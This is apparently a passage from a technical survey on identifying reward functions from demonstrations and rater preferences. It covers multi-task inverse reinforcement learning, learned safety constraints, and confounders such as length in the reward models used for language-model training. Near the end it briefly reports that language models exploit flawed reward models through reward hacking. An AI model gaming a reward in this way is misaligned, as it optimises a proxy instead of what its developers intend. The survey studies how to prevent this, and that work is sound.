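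The two-environment results rely on experts whose choices reveal how much better one action is than another. If an editor shortens 73% of long drafts and τ is 1, the advantage of shortening is 1. If the editor always shortens, the choices show only that shortening is better, and its advantage could be 0.1 or 10. Rolland and colleagues therefore exclude experts who always take the best action, as well as those who do so except for occasional random choices. Amin and Singh's procedures work with such experts only because the observer can keep changing the alternatives until the expert's choice changes.

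Rolland and colleagues show that the rank condition stays the same if the entropy bonus is replaced by any smooth, strongly convex penalty on the choice probabilities. But the recovered reward depends on which penalty the observer assumes, so a wrong assumption can give the wrong reward even when the condition holds. The observer also needs to know τ to determine the size of the reward, because doubling both τ and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged.

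Rare actions make the probabilities hard to estimate. If τ is 1 and one of two actions is worse by 7, the expert takes it about once in 1,100 visits to that state. The formula for the reward uses the logarithm of this probability, so an observer would need thousands of visits to estimate it well. People also make mistakes that the model doesn't allow for. An editor who prefers short drafts but wrongly believes that a colleague will reset the length anyway may choose at random, and an observer using the formula would conclude that the editor is indifferent.

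The experts must also share a reward, which is doubtful if they are different people. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one expert whose environment changes, such as an investor. Suppose we observe two editors: a patient one who doesn't care about length, and a myopic one who gets one point for each step that ends with a short draft. The patient editor chooses a short draft 50% of the time, and the myopic one 73%. If we assume they share a reward, the equations have an exact solution, the mixed reward, which gives two points for starting a step with a long draft, although neither editor values long drafts.

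## Can a common reward be separated from what each task or rater adds?

Two drivers may both want to avoid collisions, though one is hurrying to work and the other prefers a scenic route. They share only part of their reward, whereas the identification results for behaviour require the whole reward to be the same. Each driver's reward is a shared part plus an individual part, as in the additive model, so the data alone can't separate the two and every method has to add an assumption.

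### When developers know each task's reward

Developers can sometimes write down the local part themselves. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, divide a robot's reward in task t into

rₜ = r̄ₜ + r_cs.

The task reward r̄ₜ covers the job itself, such as closing a drawer. The "common-sense" reward r_cs covers how the robot should behave during any job, such as handling objects gently. The method assumes that developers know r̄ₜ, and it learns r_cs from expert demonstrations. This split has the same form as Amin and colleagues' θ + R, but the method has to learn from a fixed set of demonstrations.

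One network, f, serves all the tasks. In each task, a separate agent trains on r̄ₜ + f, while a classifier estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert:

D = exp(f + r̄ₜ) / (exp(f + r̄ₜ) + πₜ),

where πₜ is the probability that the agent would take that action. Improving the classifier raises f on steps that experts take and agents do not. Since r̄ₜ is already in the formula, f has to explain only what is left. Since all tasks share f, a habit peculiar to one task is a poor explanation.

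They tested this on a simulated robot arm with two simple common-sense rewards. One was for keeping the hand near a target speed, and the other was for keeping the total size of the motor commands near a target. Neither depends on the task, so a correctly learned reward should work in any task. The table shows how close new agents came to each target, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Source of demonstrations | New agent's task | Speed | Command size |
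|---|---|---|---|
| Five targets in one task | Same task, new targets | 0.82–0.93 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Five targets in one task | Other tasks | 0.20–0.50 | 0.43–0.63 |
| Five targets in each of six tasks | An unseen task | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| None (task reward only) | The same unseen task | 0.40 | 0.52 |

A reward learned from one task worked about as well in other tasks as using no common-sense reward. A reward learned from six tasks transferred well, and its correlation with the true speed reward was 0.88 on the unseen task. But the number of contexts also rose from five to thirty, so the improvement could come from having more contexts, more varied contexts, or both.

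With one target in one task, the method failed even in that task. The agent that trained alongside f learned the right speed, but a new agent trained on the final reward did not, and the learned reward's correlation with the true one was only 0.18. Unidentifiability can't explain this, because any reward that fully accounted for the expert's behaviour would reproduce it in the same task. Glazer and colleagues point to the training procedure, which updates the reward and the agent in turn and does not guarantee that the final reward can train another agent.

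The method chooses among the possible splits by assuming that every r̄ₜ is correct. The experiments do not test this assumption, because they gave the method the same task rewards used to train the experts. An error common to all tasks would end up in f. For example, if every stated task reward left out a bonus for finishing quickly, f would reward haste as if it were common sense. The experiments did test removing the split. A method that learned a whole reward for each task completed the unseen task only 64% to 68% of the time, even though it had been given demonstrations of that task.

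### Constraints that hold in every task

A safety constraint is an extreme kind of common-sense reward, with a penalty so large that no task justifies incurring it. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) posed the problem of learning one constraint from several tasks. If a demonstration earns the highest task reward the constraint permits, any way of doing the task that would earn more must pass through at least one forbidden state. This inference requires knowing each task's reward, because otherwise a driver's detour could be explained by either a forbidden area or a preference for that route.

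*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) develops a version for neural networks, again with known task rewards. The method trains an agent on each task to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint, then changes the constraint to penalise what the agents do but the experts don't, and repeats both steps.

With one task, the learned constraint can forbid far too much. The agents compared with the expert usually get a bonus for varied behaviour, so they visit every reachable state now and then. The constraint that best separates them from the expert therefore forbids every state the expert did not visit. If the expert walks from the kitchen door to the sink, the constraint forbids the floor by the window, even though the walk provides no evidence about that floor. If another task takes an expert to the window, and experts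 are always safe, the constraint can't forbid that floor.

Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the constraint is identifiable. Let the list ρ record how often an expert takes each action in each state, and let c list the penalties, with the rule that ρ·c must not exceed zero. An expert who could earn more by breaking the rule goes right up to the limit, so ρ·c = 0. For any two such experts,

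(ρ₁ − ρ₂)·c = 0,

so each new expert who differs in an independent direction removes one dimension from the possible constraints. They require as many experts as there are combinations of state and action, which is 400 for 100 states and four actions, and conclude that c is then unique up to scale. Strictly, the differences leave at least one more freedom. Every ρ has the same total, so adding one number to all the penalties keeps the equations true, and only the limit of zero rules that out.

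They consider full identification too strong a goal, and prove a weaker guarantee for tasks drawn at random from some distribution. With enough tasks, the learned constraint leads to behaviour that is nearly as safe and rewarding as the experts', on average over new tasks from that distribution. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, and halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Because the guarantee is only an average, there can still be a serious violation in a rare task.

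In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. The network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. Training a single constraint on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze. One task was enough in simpler tests where the researchers specified which quantity mattered, such as speed.

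Kim and colleagues tested imperfect experts by adding noise to the experts' actions. The method no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the resulting agent was as safe as the expert and earned more reward. Kim and colleagues did not test incorrect task rewards. The maze agents performed the same ten tasks that the experts had demonstrated, so the experiment does not directly measure performance on new tasks.

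Even with correct task rewards, the recovered constraint depends on the dynamics. A safe driver never enters a state from which a crash is unavoidable, such as travelling at high speed just in front of a tree, so forbidding all such states leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* and show that an idealised form of the method returns this whole set of states, not the location of the tree. Their proof treats one task, but the reasoning applies to every task with the same car, so adding such tasks does not help to isolate the tree's location. A car with weaker brakes would need a wider margin than the learned constraint provides.

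The larger set is useful for a controller on the same machine because it shows where to stop while stopping is still possible. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies the multi-task method to functions that controllers use to keep a system safe. It still assumes that the task rewards are known.

### When the local preferences are unknown

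Newer methods assume other structure instead of known task rewards. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the shared part is a set of strictly forbidden states and the local part is a weighted sum of known features. Their method sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups with similar preferences, fits weights for each group, and adds forbidden states one at a time.

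It chooses these states by how much they raise the likelihood of the demonstrations. For a group with reward R, a permitted path has probability

exp(R(path))/Z,

where Z adds up exp(R) over all permitted paths. Forbidding a state that nobody visited removes terms from Z but leaves every observed path permitted, so the likelihood can never fall. Only a threshold on the improvement stops the method from forbidding every unvisited state.

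Shah and colleagues tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid with forbidden water, using ten paths from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. The method marked the water as forbidden, but also marked some ordinary squares that neither expert had visited. This experiment tests the tie-breaking assumption, which partly fails because a square that nobody has a reason to visit can look the same as a forbidden one. The method would put a mild preference that everyone shares into each group's weights, not into the shared part.

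Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people's choices combine a few common patterns in different proportions. Their method can then infer a person's reward in a state they never visited, provided that the people who did visit it differ along all the patterns. Their experiments support this claim about coverage. To turn choices into rewards, they also assume that, in each state, a known weighted average of the rewards for the actions is the same for everyone. This assumption fixes the one number per state that choices leave undetermined, but it also rules out one person simply liking a state more than another person does.

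*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) uses one label for each context's dynamics and another for its goal, and learns a separate reward term for each. It can then add the terms for a combination missing from the training demonstrations, such as a goal and a surface that experts had only demonstrated separately. Both must have appeared somewhere in training, and the method also needs a few expert states from the new combination. It outperformed the compared methods on such combinations in simulation, where the environment supplied the labels.

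### Raters who write their own prompts

With language models, the person who judges the answers often also writes the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the rater's objective can then influence both the prompt and the judgment. For instance, medical experts may ask about niche topics and also prefer technical answers. A reward model may then learn that preference as a property of the topic rather than of the rater.

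To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public data set in which people had judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Other researchers had added synthetic labels, so every pair of answers had a judgement under both objectives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, half judged under each objective, and varied ρ, the share of comparisons in which the objective matched the type of prompt. At ρ = 0.5 the objective and the prompt type are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they always match, as in the original data.

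They compared three designs, all of which received the rater's objective but not the type of prompt:

- The *base* model takes the objective as one more input.
- The *multihead* model computes one set of features for all raters and has a separate output for each objective.
- The *adversarial* model adds a second network that tries to guess the objective from those features, and trains the features to make guessing hard.

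The table gives percentage accuracy on new comparisons. In mismatched cases, the model had to predict, for example, how a rater concerned with helpfulness would judge answers to a prompt written to elicit harm.

| ρ | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
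| 0.6 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

At ρ = 1, the training data contain no mismatched comparisons, so prompt type and objective always coincide and more data of the same kind would not help. All three designs scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the more elaborate ones did slightly worse than the base model. At ρ = 0.9, about 3,000 mismatched comparisons were enough to raise the adversarial model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points.

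The results only weakly support Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's claim that the multihead design makes the model more robust to confounding. The multihead model's lead over the base model on mismatched cases was largest, at 2.9 points, at ρ = 0.5, where there is no confounding, and shrank to 0.4 points at ρ = 0.9. The design may just suit the data better. The adversarial model's lead over the multihead model grew from 0.8 points to 2.6 over the same range, which is closer to the pattern expected of a remedy for confounding.

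The approach assumes that developers know each rater's objective and that every objective occurs with every relevant kind of text. The experiments test the second assumption by varying ρ, but they don't test the first, because the objective labels were always correct. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that objectives are rarely observed directly in real systems. The models share only features between objectives and do not extract a common reward. Assigning prompts to raters at random would prevent the confounding.

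### Factors that every rater uses

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to recover the factors that should determine a reward, then fit the reward to them, in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. Their first theorem applies when developers can measure a *surrogate* for the confounder, such as the number of words. They assume that an invertible function turns hidden factors into text, and call a factor spurious if it depends on the surrogate. If changing the surrogate changes the probability of every event that involves the spurious factors, two values of the surrogate are enough to recover the remaining factors, up to an invertible transformation. The earlier theorems for nonlinear mixtures needed more values because they recovered each factor separately.

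The tie-breaking assumption is that anything related to the surrogate is spurious. This works when raters reward length itself and length is unrelated to helpfulness. If helpful answers tend to be longer, helpfulness is related to the surrogate too, so it counts as spurious under this assumption and the method should discard it.

The second theorem needs many raters but no surrogate. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, and the theorem recovers the factors that all raters use. For example, if one rater responds to helpfulness and length, and another to helpfulness and tone, they share only helpfulness. For n hidden factors, the raters' weights must vary in n independent directions, which takes at least n raters.

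These common factors are the right ones if two further conditions hold. Every rater must respond to every genuine factor, and each spurious factor must leave at least one rater unaffected, though developers need not know which one. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor used by every rater would look the same as a genuine one, so this method can't remove the constant length bonus either. Adding raters can only shorten the list of common factors. This removes length if a new rater doesn't care about it, but it can also remove a genuine factor such as accuracy for the same reason.

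The experiments cover only the theorem with a surrogate. In one, the researchers added "Yes, you are right" mostly to correct answers in training and then weakened that link in testing. Their method's worst accuracy across the test conditions was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. In another, positive shoe reviews in training mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The worst accuracy there was 60% for their method and 31% for the ordinary model.

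Much of that gain may not come from separating the factors. On the shoe reviews, a reward model trained on all the recovered factors, including the spurious ones, still reached 55% in the worst case. Dropping the spurious factors added only five points, although it reduced the average score on a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

### Reasons as a source of identification

A rater can also say why one option is better, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest collecting such reasons along with the preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a training method called ReCouPLe. Suppose a robot's training comparisons always show a large red box and a small blue one, and the rater always prefers the robot to pick up the red one. These choices fit a preference for either size or redness,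 but the reason "the box is larger" is evidence for size.

ReCouPLe represents a course of action by a list of learned features φ, and uses a fixed language model to turn the task description and the reason into lists θ and ψ. The reward is φ·θ. The method splits φ into a part along the reason and a part perpendicular to it:

φ = φ∥ + φ⊥, where φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ)ψ.

It trains φ so that φ∥·θ alone predicts the rater's choice. In the stricter of two versions, φ⊥·θ must also be about equal for the two options, so that nothing outside the reason explains the choice. The direction to keep comes from a person's words, whereas the linear theorems used differences between contexts to find directions to remove.

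The reason does not identify size by itself, however. The features are learned, so if red and large always coincide, the network can place redness along the direction for "larger" and still meet every training target. It helps to have another task with the same reason in which the larger object is blue. One direction then has to work for both tasks, and size does this more simply than colour. (A network could still recognise the task from the robot's movements and use colour differently in each.)

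Hwang and colleagues' main experiment has this structure. In four simulated tasks, the robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in two of the tasks and always blue in the other two. The table shows average accuracy across the four tasks after the researchers swapped the colours.

| Training | Measurements of the scene as input | Images as input |
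|---|---|---|
| Each task separately, no reasons | 80.6% | 32.3% |
| Four tasks together, no reasons | 86.4% | 70.5% |
| Four tasks together, reasons as an extra prediction target | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| Four tasks together, ReCouPLe (stricter version) | 87.8% | 98.5% |

With images, where colour is easy to see, training on four tasks together more than doubled accuracy without reasons, and ReCouPLe, which uses reasons, removed most of the remaining errors. With direct measurements, reasons added little beyond training on the four tasks. The comparison did not include a single-task model trained with reasons, so it does not show whether reasons can replace additional contexts or only make better use of them.

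Not every comparison needs a reason. In a version with two tasks, ReCouPLe's accuracy on picking up the larger cube after a colour swap was 82%, and it was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. A model trained on that task without any reasons reached 54%. Using 16 different phrasings of the reason raised ReCouPLe's accuracy to 87%.

ReCouPLe breaks the tie by assuming that the stated reason is the true one and that nothing else about the two options should count. The experiments test whether it can use correct reasons, but not what happens when reasons are wrong, because a program wrote all the reasons from the known objective. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy. For example, a rater who is drawn to a language model's longer answers may sincerely call them "more thorough". ReCouPLe would then train the reward model to attribute those choices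 to thoroughness, even when the answers differ only in length.

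## Can anyone check that the training contexts are varied enough?

Developers can use data to check the diversity conditions in these theorems that involve only measurable quantities, but not those that also involve confounders and noise that nobody has identified yet.

| Condition | What it involves | Can a developer estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of M (two experts with one reward) | Dynamics and discount factors | Yes, given the discount factors |
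| Invertible G (causal Dantzig) | Average products of the measured features | Yes |
| Linear general position | The same products, plus each feature's correlation with the noise | Only partly, because the noise depends on the unknown objective |
| Full rank of F (confounders linked to the rating) | Each confounder's link to the rating | Only for confounders that someone has named |

Passing such a check establishes diversity and nothing else. In the earlier example, causal Dantzig doubled the true weight even though G was invertible.

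### Checking a rank with noisy data

For two experts to reveal their reward up to a constant, M must have rank 2|S| − 1. A developer who doesn't know the dynamics exactly has to calculate M from estimates, and random errors can make the estimated matrix's rank too high, because rank counts every independent direction, however small. If two environments are identical, M has rank |S|. But separate samples from them will give slightly different estimates, and the estimated matrix will almost certainly have the full rank of 2|S| − 1. Sampling error can also make the wind on a windy grid appear to depend on the expert's actions, which hides that the reward is unidentifiable.

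*Singular values* measure how strong the directions in a matrix are. The smallest singular value of M is always zero, because behaviour never determines the constant. The second smallest is above zero exactly when M has the required rank. Rolland and colleagues prove that the true M has this rank if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, σ, satisfies

σ > ε · √(2|A|) · max(δ₁, δ₂).

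Here ε is the largest error in any estimated transition matrix, measured by how far it can stretch a vector of length one.

The proof uses *Weyl's inequality*, which guarantees that adding an error matrix changes each singular value by at most the size of that error. M contains 2|A| transition matrices, each multiplied by a discount factor, and the right-hand side is the largest total error they can produce. With four actions, a largest discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.01, the threshold is 0.01 × √8 × 0.9, or about 0.025. A computed value of 0.03 would certify the condition, but 0.02 would leave it undecided, since the true value could be anything from zero to about 0.045.

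For the patient and myopic editors, σ is 0.48 and the threshold equals ε, so even rough estimates are good enough. If the second editor had a discount factor of 0.49 instead of 0, M would still have the required rank, but σ would be only about 0.009.

Estimates this accurate can take a lot of data. For a grid with 100 states and four actions, Rolland and colleagues' bound guarantees an ε of 0.01 with 95% confidence after about 450 million observed moves per action in each environment. The bound is conservative, so fewer moves may be enough. Halving ε takes roughly four times as many moves.

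This method can show that a singular value is above zero, but no noisy estimate can show that one is exactly zero. This limits Rolland and colleagues' other test, which checks whether the observed experts are enough to predict behaviour in a particular new environment. When the reward isn't identifiable, passing that test requires extra singular values to be exactly zero, so a developer can't certify a pass from estimated dynamics.

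### A diversity estimate for ratings

For ratings, Zhou and colleagues suggest a diagnostic that doesn't require anyone to name the confounders. Calculate each feature's correlation with the rating in every context, and take the gap between the highest and lowest values. The estimate is the median of these gaps over all features:

γ̂ = medianⱼ (maxₑ ρ̂ⱼₑ − minₑ ρ̂ⱼₑ),

where ρ̂ⱼₑ is the correlation of feature j with the rating in context e. For images, they calculate it on the features that an ordinarily trained network has learned. The table shows the estimate beside IRM's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst.

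| Images | Setting | Estimate | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | Low diversity | 0.12 | 61% |
| ColoredMNIST | High diversity | 0.45 | 84% |
| CelebA | Strong shared bias | 0.18 | 82% |
| CelebA | No shared bias | 0.38 | 90% |
| Waterbirds | Strong shared bias | 0.22 | 74% |
| Waterbirds | No shared bias | 0.42 | 86% |

Within each set of images, accuracy is higher in the setting with the higher estimate. But each set has only two settings, and for CelebA and Waterbirds the better setting also removed the average bias. The estimates also aren't comparable between sets, because an estimate of 0.18 goes with 82% accuracy on CelebA, while 0.22 goes with 74% on Waterbirds. Zhou and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse contexts when the estimate is "small", but don't give a threshold.

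In the low-diversity setting of ColoredMNIST, the true γ is zero but the estimate is 0.12. Sampling error probably accounts for some of the difference, because the estimate is a gap between a maximum and a minimum, which can't be negative, so noise tends to raise it. With ten contexts of 200 answers each, a feature with no correlation with the rating in any context would show an average gap of about 0.22. Zhou and colleagues' practical guide puts the estimate into their formula for the critical sample size. With 0.12, the formula gives a finite sample size, although no amount of data would be enough when γ is zero.

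Even with unlimited data, the median can hide a constant confounder. Suppose five features have these correlations with the rating:

| Feature | Context A | Context B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Length | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Confident tone | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Flattery | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Bullet points | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The median gap is 0.40, about as high as in the better settings above, although length never varies. Checking each gap separately doesn't help, because length and helpfulness both have a gap of zero. The median could also be zero even when every confounder varied widely, if most of the features belonged to the objective.

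Zhou and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the median gap that unlimited data would give. They assume that at least half of the confounders vary, so up to half may not vary at all. They also don't connect the median to the smallest eigenvalue of F, so their result doesn't cover combinations of confounders.

The estimate also depends on the network used to calculate it. As a network trained with IRM on ColoredMNIST, the estimate calculated from its features fell from 0.040 to 0.011, while its worst-group accuracy rose from 71% to 84%. Zhou and colleagues explain that the network was learning to ignore colour. Because a low estimate can mean either that the contexts are too similar or that the network has already discarded the confounder, they recommend using an ordinarily trained network. Even then, a high estimate shows that many features vary but doesn't establish that every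 confounder does.

A low invariance penalty during training isn't evidence that the contexts are varied either. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that when the contexts are very similar and confounders predict the label well, a model that relies on the confounders can satisfy the practical form of IRM's constraint. The penalty may become large only in new contexts.

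### How many directions are there?

Even a developer who could measure diversity perfectly would need to know how much is enough. The K + 1 threshold depends on the number of confounder directions, which is usually unknown. The older formula from Arjovsky and colleagues depends instead on the rank of the learned representation, and with ten measured features the number of contexts it requires ranges from 2 to 20.

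For linear mixtures with d measured features, K is at most d − 1 if at least one dimension belongs to the objective, so d suitably varied contexts are enough. Collecting that many contexts is feasible for ten features, but not for the thousands inside a language model.

The data can give a lower limit on the number of confounder directions. Suppose 20 groups of raters have different reward weights, and the differences between groups clearly span six dimensions. In the additive model, there must then be at least six confounder directions. There could also be a seventh that has the same strength in every group.

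As contexts are added, the rank can stop growing before every direction has been covered. On Rolland and colleagues' windy grid, experts beyond the fourth did not reduce the ambiguity, and the reward was still unidentifiable. Rolland and colleagues could tell because the theory gives the required rank from the number of states and experts, but rating data provide no such target.

### When nobody recorded the contexts

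Developers often merge data from many sources without recording where each example came from. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show in *ZIN* that developers then can't identify the invariant features without further information or assumptions. Their example has two yes-or-no features, which we can read as whether an answer passes a helpfulness check and whether it is long. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the rating under two possible explanations, with equal amounts of data from contexts A and B.

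| Explanation | Check: A, B | Check: merged | Length: A, B | Length: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check is the objective | 75%, 75% | 75% | 80%, 90% | 85% |
| Length is the objective | 80%, 70% | 75% | 85%, 85% | 85% |

In both cases, the two features' errors are independent for any given rating. Both features therefore agree with the rating in 63.75% of the merged data, only the check does in 11.25%, only length does in 21.25%, and neither does in 3.75%. Because the merged data are identical in both cases, no algorithm can tell from them which explanation is true. With context labels, the answer is obvious because only one feature has a stable relation to the rating across contexts.

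Some methods are designed to infer the contexts. Lin and colleagues tested one called EIIL, which uses an ordinarily trained model's predictions to divide the data into contexts. They made two versions of ColoredMNIST, one with the digit's shape as the objective and the other with its colour. The table shows accuracy when the confounder's relation to the label is reversed.

| Method | Has context labels? | Shape is the objective | Colour is the objective |
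|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL does well on the usual benchmark because the feature that ordinary training prefers there is the confounder. When the preferred feature is not the confounder, EIIL does much worse than ordinary training.

Lin and colleagues' method, also called ZIN, uses an extra variable Z recorded with each example, such as the time or place of collection. It learns to divide the data into contexts based on Z, looking for the division that makes the current model's invariance penalty as large as possible. At the same time, it trains the model to keep both its prediction error and that penalty low. The analyst sets the number of contexts in advance, but this choice had little effect in the paper's tests.

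Let H(Y | A) be the uncertainty about the rating Y that remains once we know A. ZIN recovers the objective features under two main conditions:

- For every division based on Z, H(Y | objective features, division) = H(Y | objective features). Knowing the context must add nothing about the rating once the objective features are known.
- For each confounder, some division based on Z makes H(Y | confounder, division) smaller than H(Y | confounder) by at least a fixed amount. Every confounder's relation to the rating must therefore vary with Z.

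They prove that both conditions are also necessary for ZIN. If the equality fails, the method leaves out part of the objective. If a confounder has no suitable division, the method includes that confounder. But a developer can't test either condition without already knowing which features belong to the objective and which are confounders. The guarantee covers selecting features and linear combinations of them, but not general neural networks.

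In a simulation where a confounder's link changed over time, ZIN used the time of each example and reached a worst-case accuracy of 85.4%. IRM reached 85.5% with the true contexts, and ordinary training reached 57.3%. On photographs, ZIN's results depended on how much extra information it had. The task was to recognise smiling, with gender as the confounder and other annotations, such as youth or eyeglasses, as Z. Worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as ordinary training, but 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with contexts based on gender.

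Including more information in Z makes it more likely that every confounder varies with Z, but also more likely that something in Z affects the rating directly. For language-model ratings, the collection date might be suitable, unless the instructions to raters changed while the ratings were being collected. The rater's identity would be unsuitable if raters have different standards.

### Splits that destroy the invariance

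Developers can also create contexts by splitting one data set, but splitting on a badly chosen variable can destroy the invariance. Lin and colleagues prove that this happens when the split depends on the label, or when a method can assign each example to a context separately, as EIIL does.

Suppose the rating equals helpfulness plus noise, each with mean zero and variance 1. Helpfulness then predicts the rating by the same rule everywhere. If we split the answers into those with positive ratings and those with negative ratings, answers of average helpfulness have an average rating of 0.8 in the first group and −0.8 in the second, so helpfulness no longer passes the invariance test.

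Splitting on length can do the same. Suppose length is a by-product of the rating, equal to the rating plus noise of variance 1. An answer of average helpfulness then has an average rating of 0.56 among longer-than-average answers and −0.56 among the rest, so a developer who splits the data by length to study length bias would make helpfulness look unstable. If length depended only on helpfulness and had no effect on the rating, the split would be harmless. The developer therefore has to know how a variable relates to the rating before splitting on it.

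A poor choice of Z can still improve on ordinary training. Lin and colleagues trained models to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa, then tested them in Africa. Accuracy was 66.1% when ZIN used location as Z and 62.5% when it used climate, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. They say climate did worse because it helps predict land cover directly, which violates their condition.

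### Varying the confounders that someone has named

Developers can list the confounders they suspect and check whether those varied enough. Suppose they list length and tone, and estimate each one's link to the rating in each of three contexts to within 0.1. The differences in these estimates between contexts are then accurate to within 0.2. By Weyl's inequality, the singular values of the two-by-two matrix of differences are accurate to within 0.4.

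| Estimated links of (length, tone) | Smallest singular value | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| (0, 0), (1, 0.1), (2, 0) | 0.09 | No |

A certificate of this kind covers only the listed confounders, so developers should publish the list with it.

Researchers can also create the variation on purpose. For text classification, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) builds training contexts by changing the strength of chosen spurious correlations, on the grounds that IRM can succeed only if they vary. This guarantees that the chosen features vary, but not that features the researchers overlooked do. Ng and colleagues note that methods for correcting reward models usually address a single bias, which researchers must identify first. They also report that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking without eliminating it, because the models often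 share errors. Agreement among reward models is therefore weak evidence that a confounder is absent.

Another approach adds comparisons in which neither answer should win, such as a short and a long answer of equal quality. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects the ties that most affect a model's reliance on spurious features, and describes earlier work in which training on ties reduced this reliance overall. Ties can remove a length bonus that is the same in every context, which comparing contexts cannot do. However, the information needed to remove it comes from whoever decides that the two answers are equally good. If raters rightly value a little extra length, the ties will train the model to ignore it.

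### Holding out whole contexts

Developers can train on some contexts and test on others. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), the task was to pick the odd one out of five foods. In the training data, four of the foods always came from the same category, such as fruit, so the rule "choose whatever isn't a fruit" always worked. When tested with a different common category, reward models trained this way often did no better than the 20% expected from random guessing. A test set from the original category could not have exposed the problem, however large it was.

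A model that passes may still rely on a confounder if the held-out context resembles the training contexts in the relevant way. In the earlier example, the rule using the sum of length and tone would pass in a held-out context at (2, −1), even though that context looks very different from the training contexts.

One advantage of held-out tests is that they don't require anyone to know the number of confounders. If a developer tests a model in ten contexts chosen at random from those it will face, and it passes in all ten, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it would fail in no more than about 26% of such contexts. With 60 passes out of 60, the limit is about 5%. But developers usually test on the contexts they can get, which aren't a random sample. The held-out raters may also share the training raters' bias towards length, in which case a reward model that favours length will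 agree with them more often.

### Testing the model that the reward produces

Some recent studies measure directly whether a reward model responds to length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) grouped preferred answers to mathematics questions by length and compared their average rewards. With its own method, the averages hardly varied across lengths (standard deviation 0.03), while other reward models gave clearly lower rewards to longer answers. The test doesn't cover other features, or the unusual answers that a language model may produce when it trains on the reward.

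Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can show whether the training contexts are varied enough, even if developers know the true reward of every answer. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting language model and have identical measurements on the test answers. Removing the length bias works as intended in one case and has side effects on other biases in another. In the remaining two, it lowers the true reward, once with such side effects and once without.

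A simple calculation shows why the starting model matters. Suppose the features of its answers are normally distributed, and developers remove a positive weight b on length from a linear reward. With a drift penalty of strength β, the average of any other feature then changes by

−b · c/β,

where c is the covariance between that feature and length in the starting model's answers. If the true reward is helpfulness, there are four possible outcomes:

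| Covariance of length with helpfulness | Covariance of length with confidence | Result of removing the length weight |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Zero | More helpful, confidence unchanged |
| Negative | Not zero | More helpful, confidence changes |
| Positive | Zero | Less helpful, confidence unchanged |
| Positive | Not zero | Less helpful, confidence changes |

Test answers written by other people or models don't reveal these covariances.

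Lamparth and colleagues also observed the problem in training. They trained a small language model on a reward with a length penalty, which reduced the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

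They then re-tested a published length correction on five reward models. On one set of prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all the answers were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the models penalised length after the correction, and in three of them this negative correlation was stronger than the original correlation. The pooled figure didn't show this, which matters because a language model chooses among answers to one prompt.

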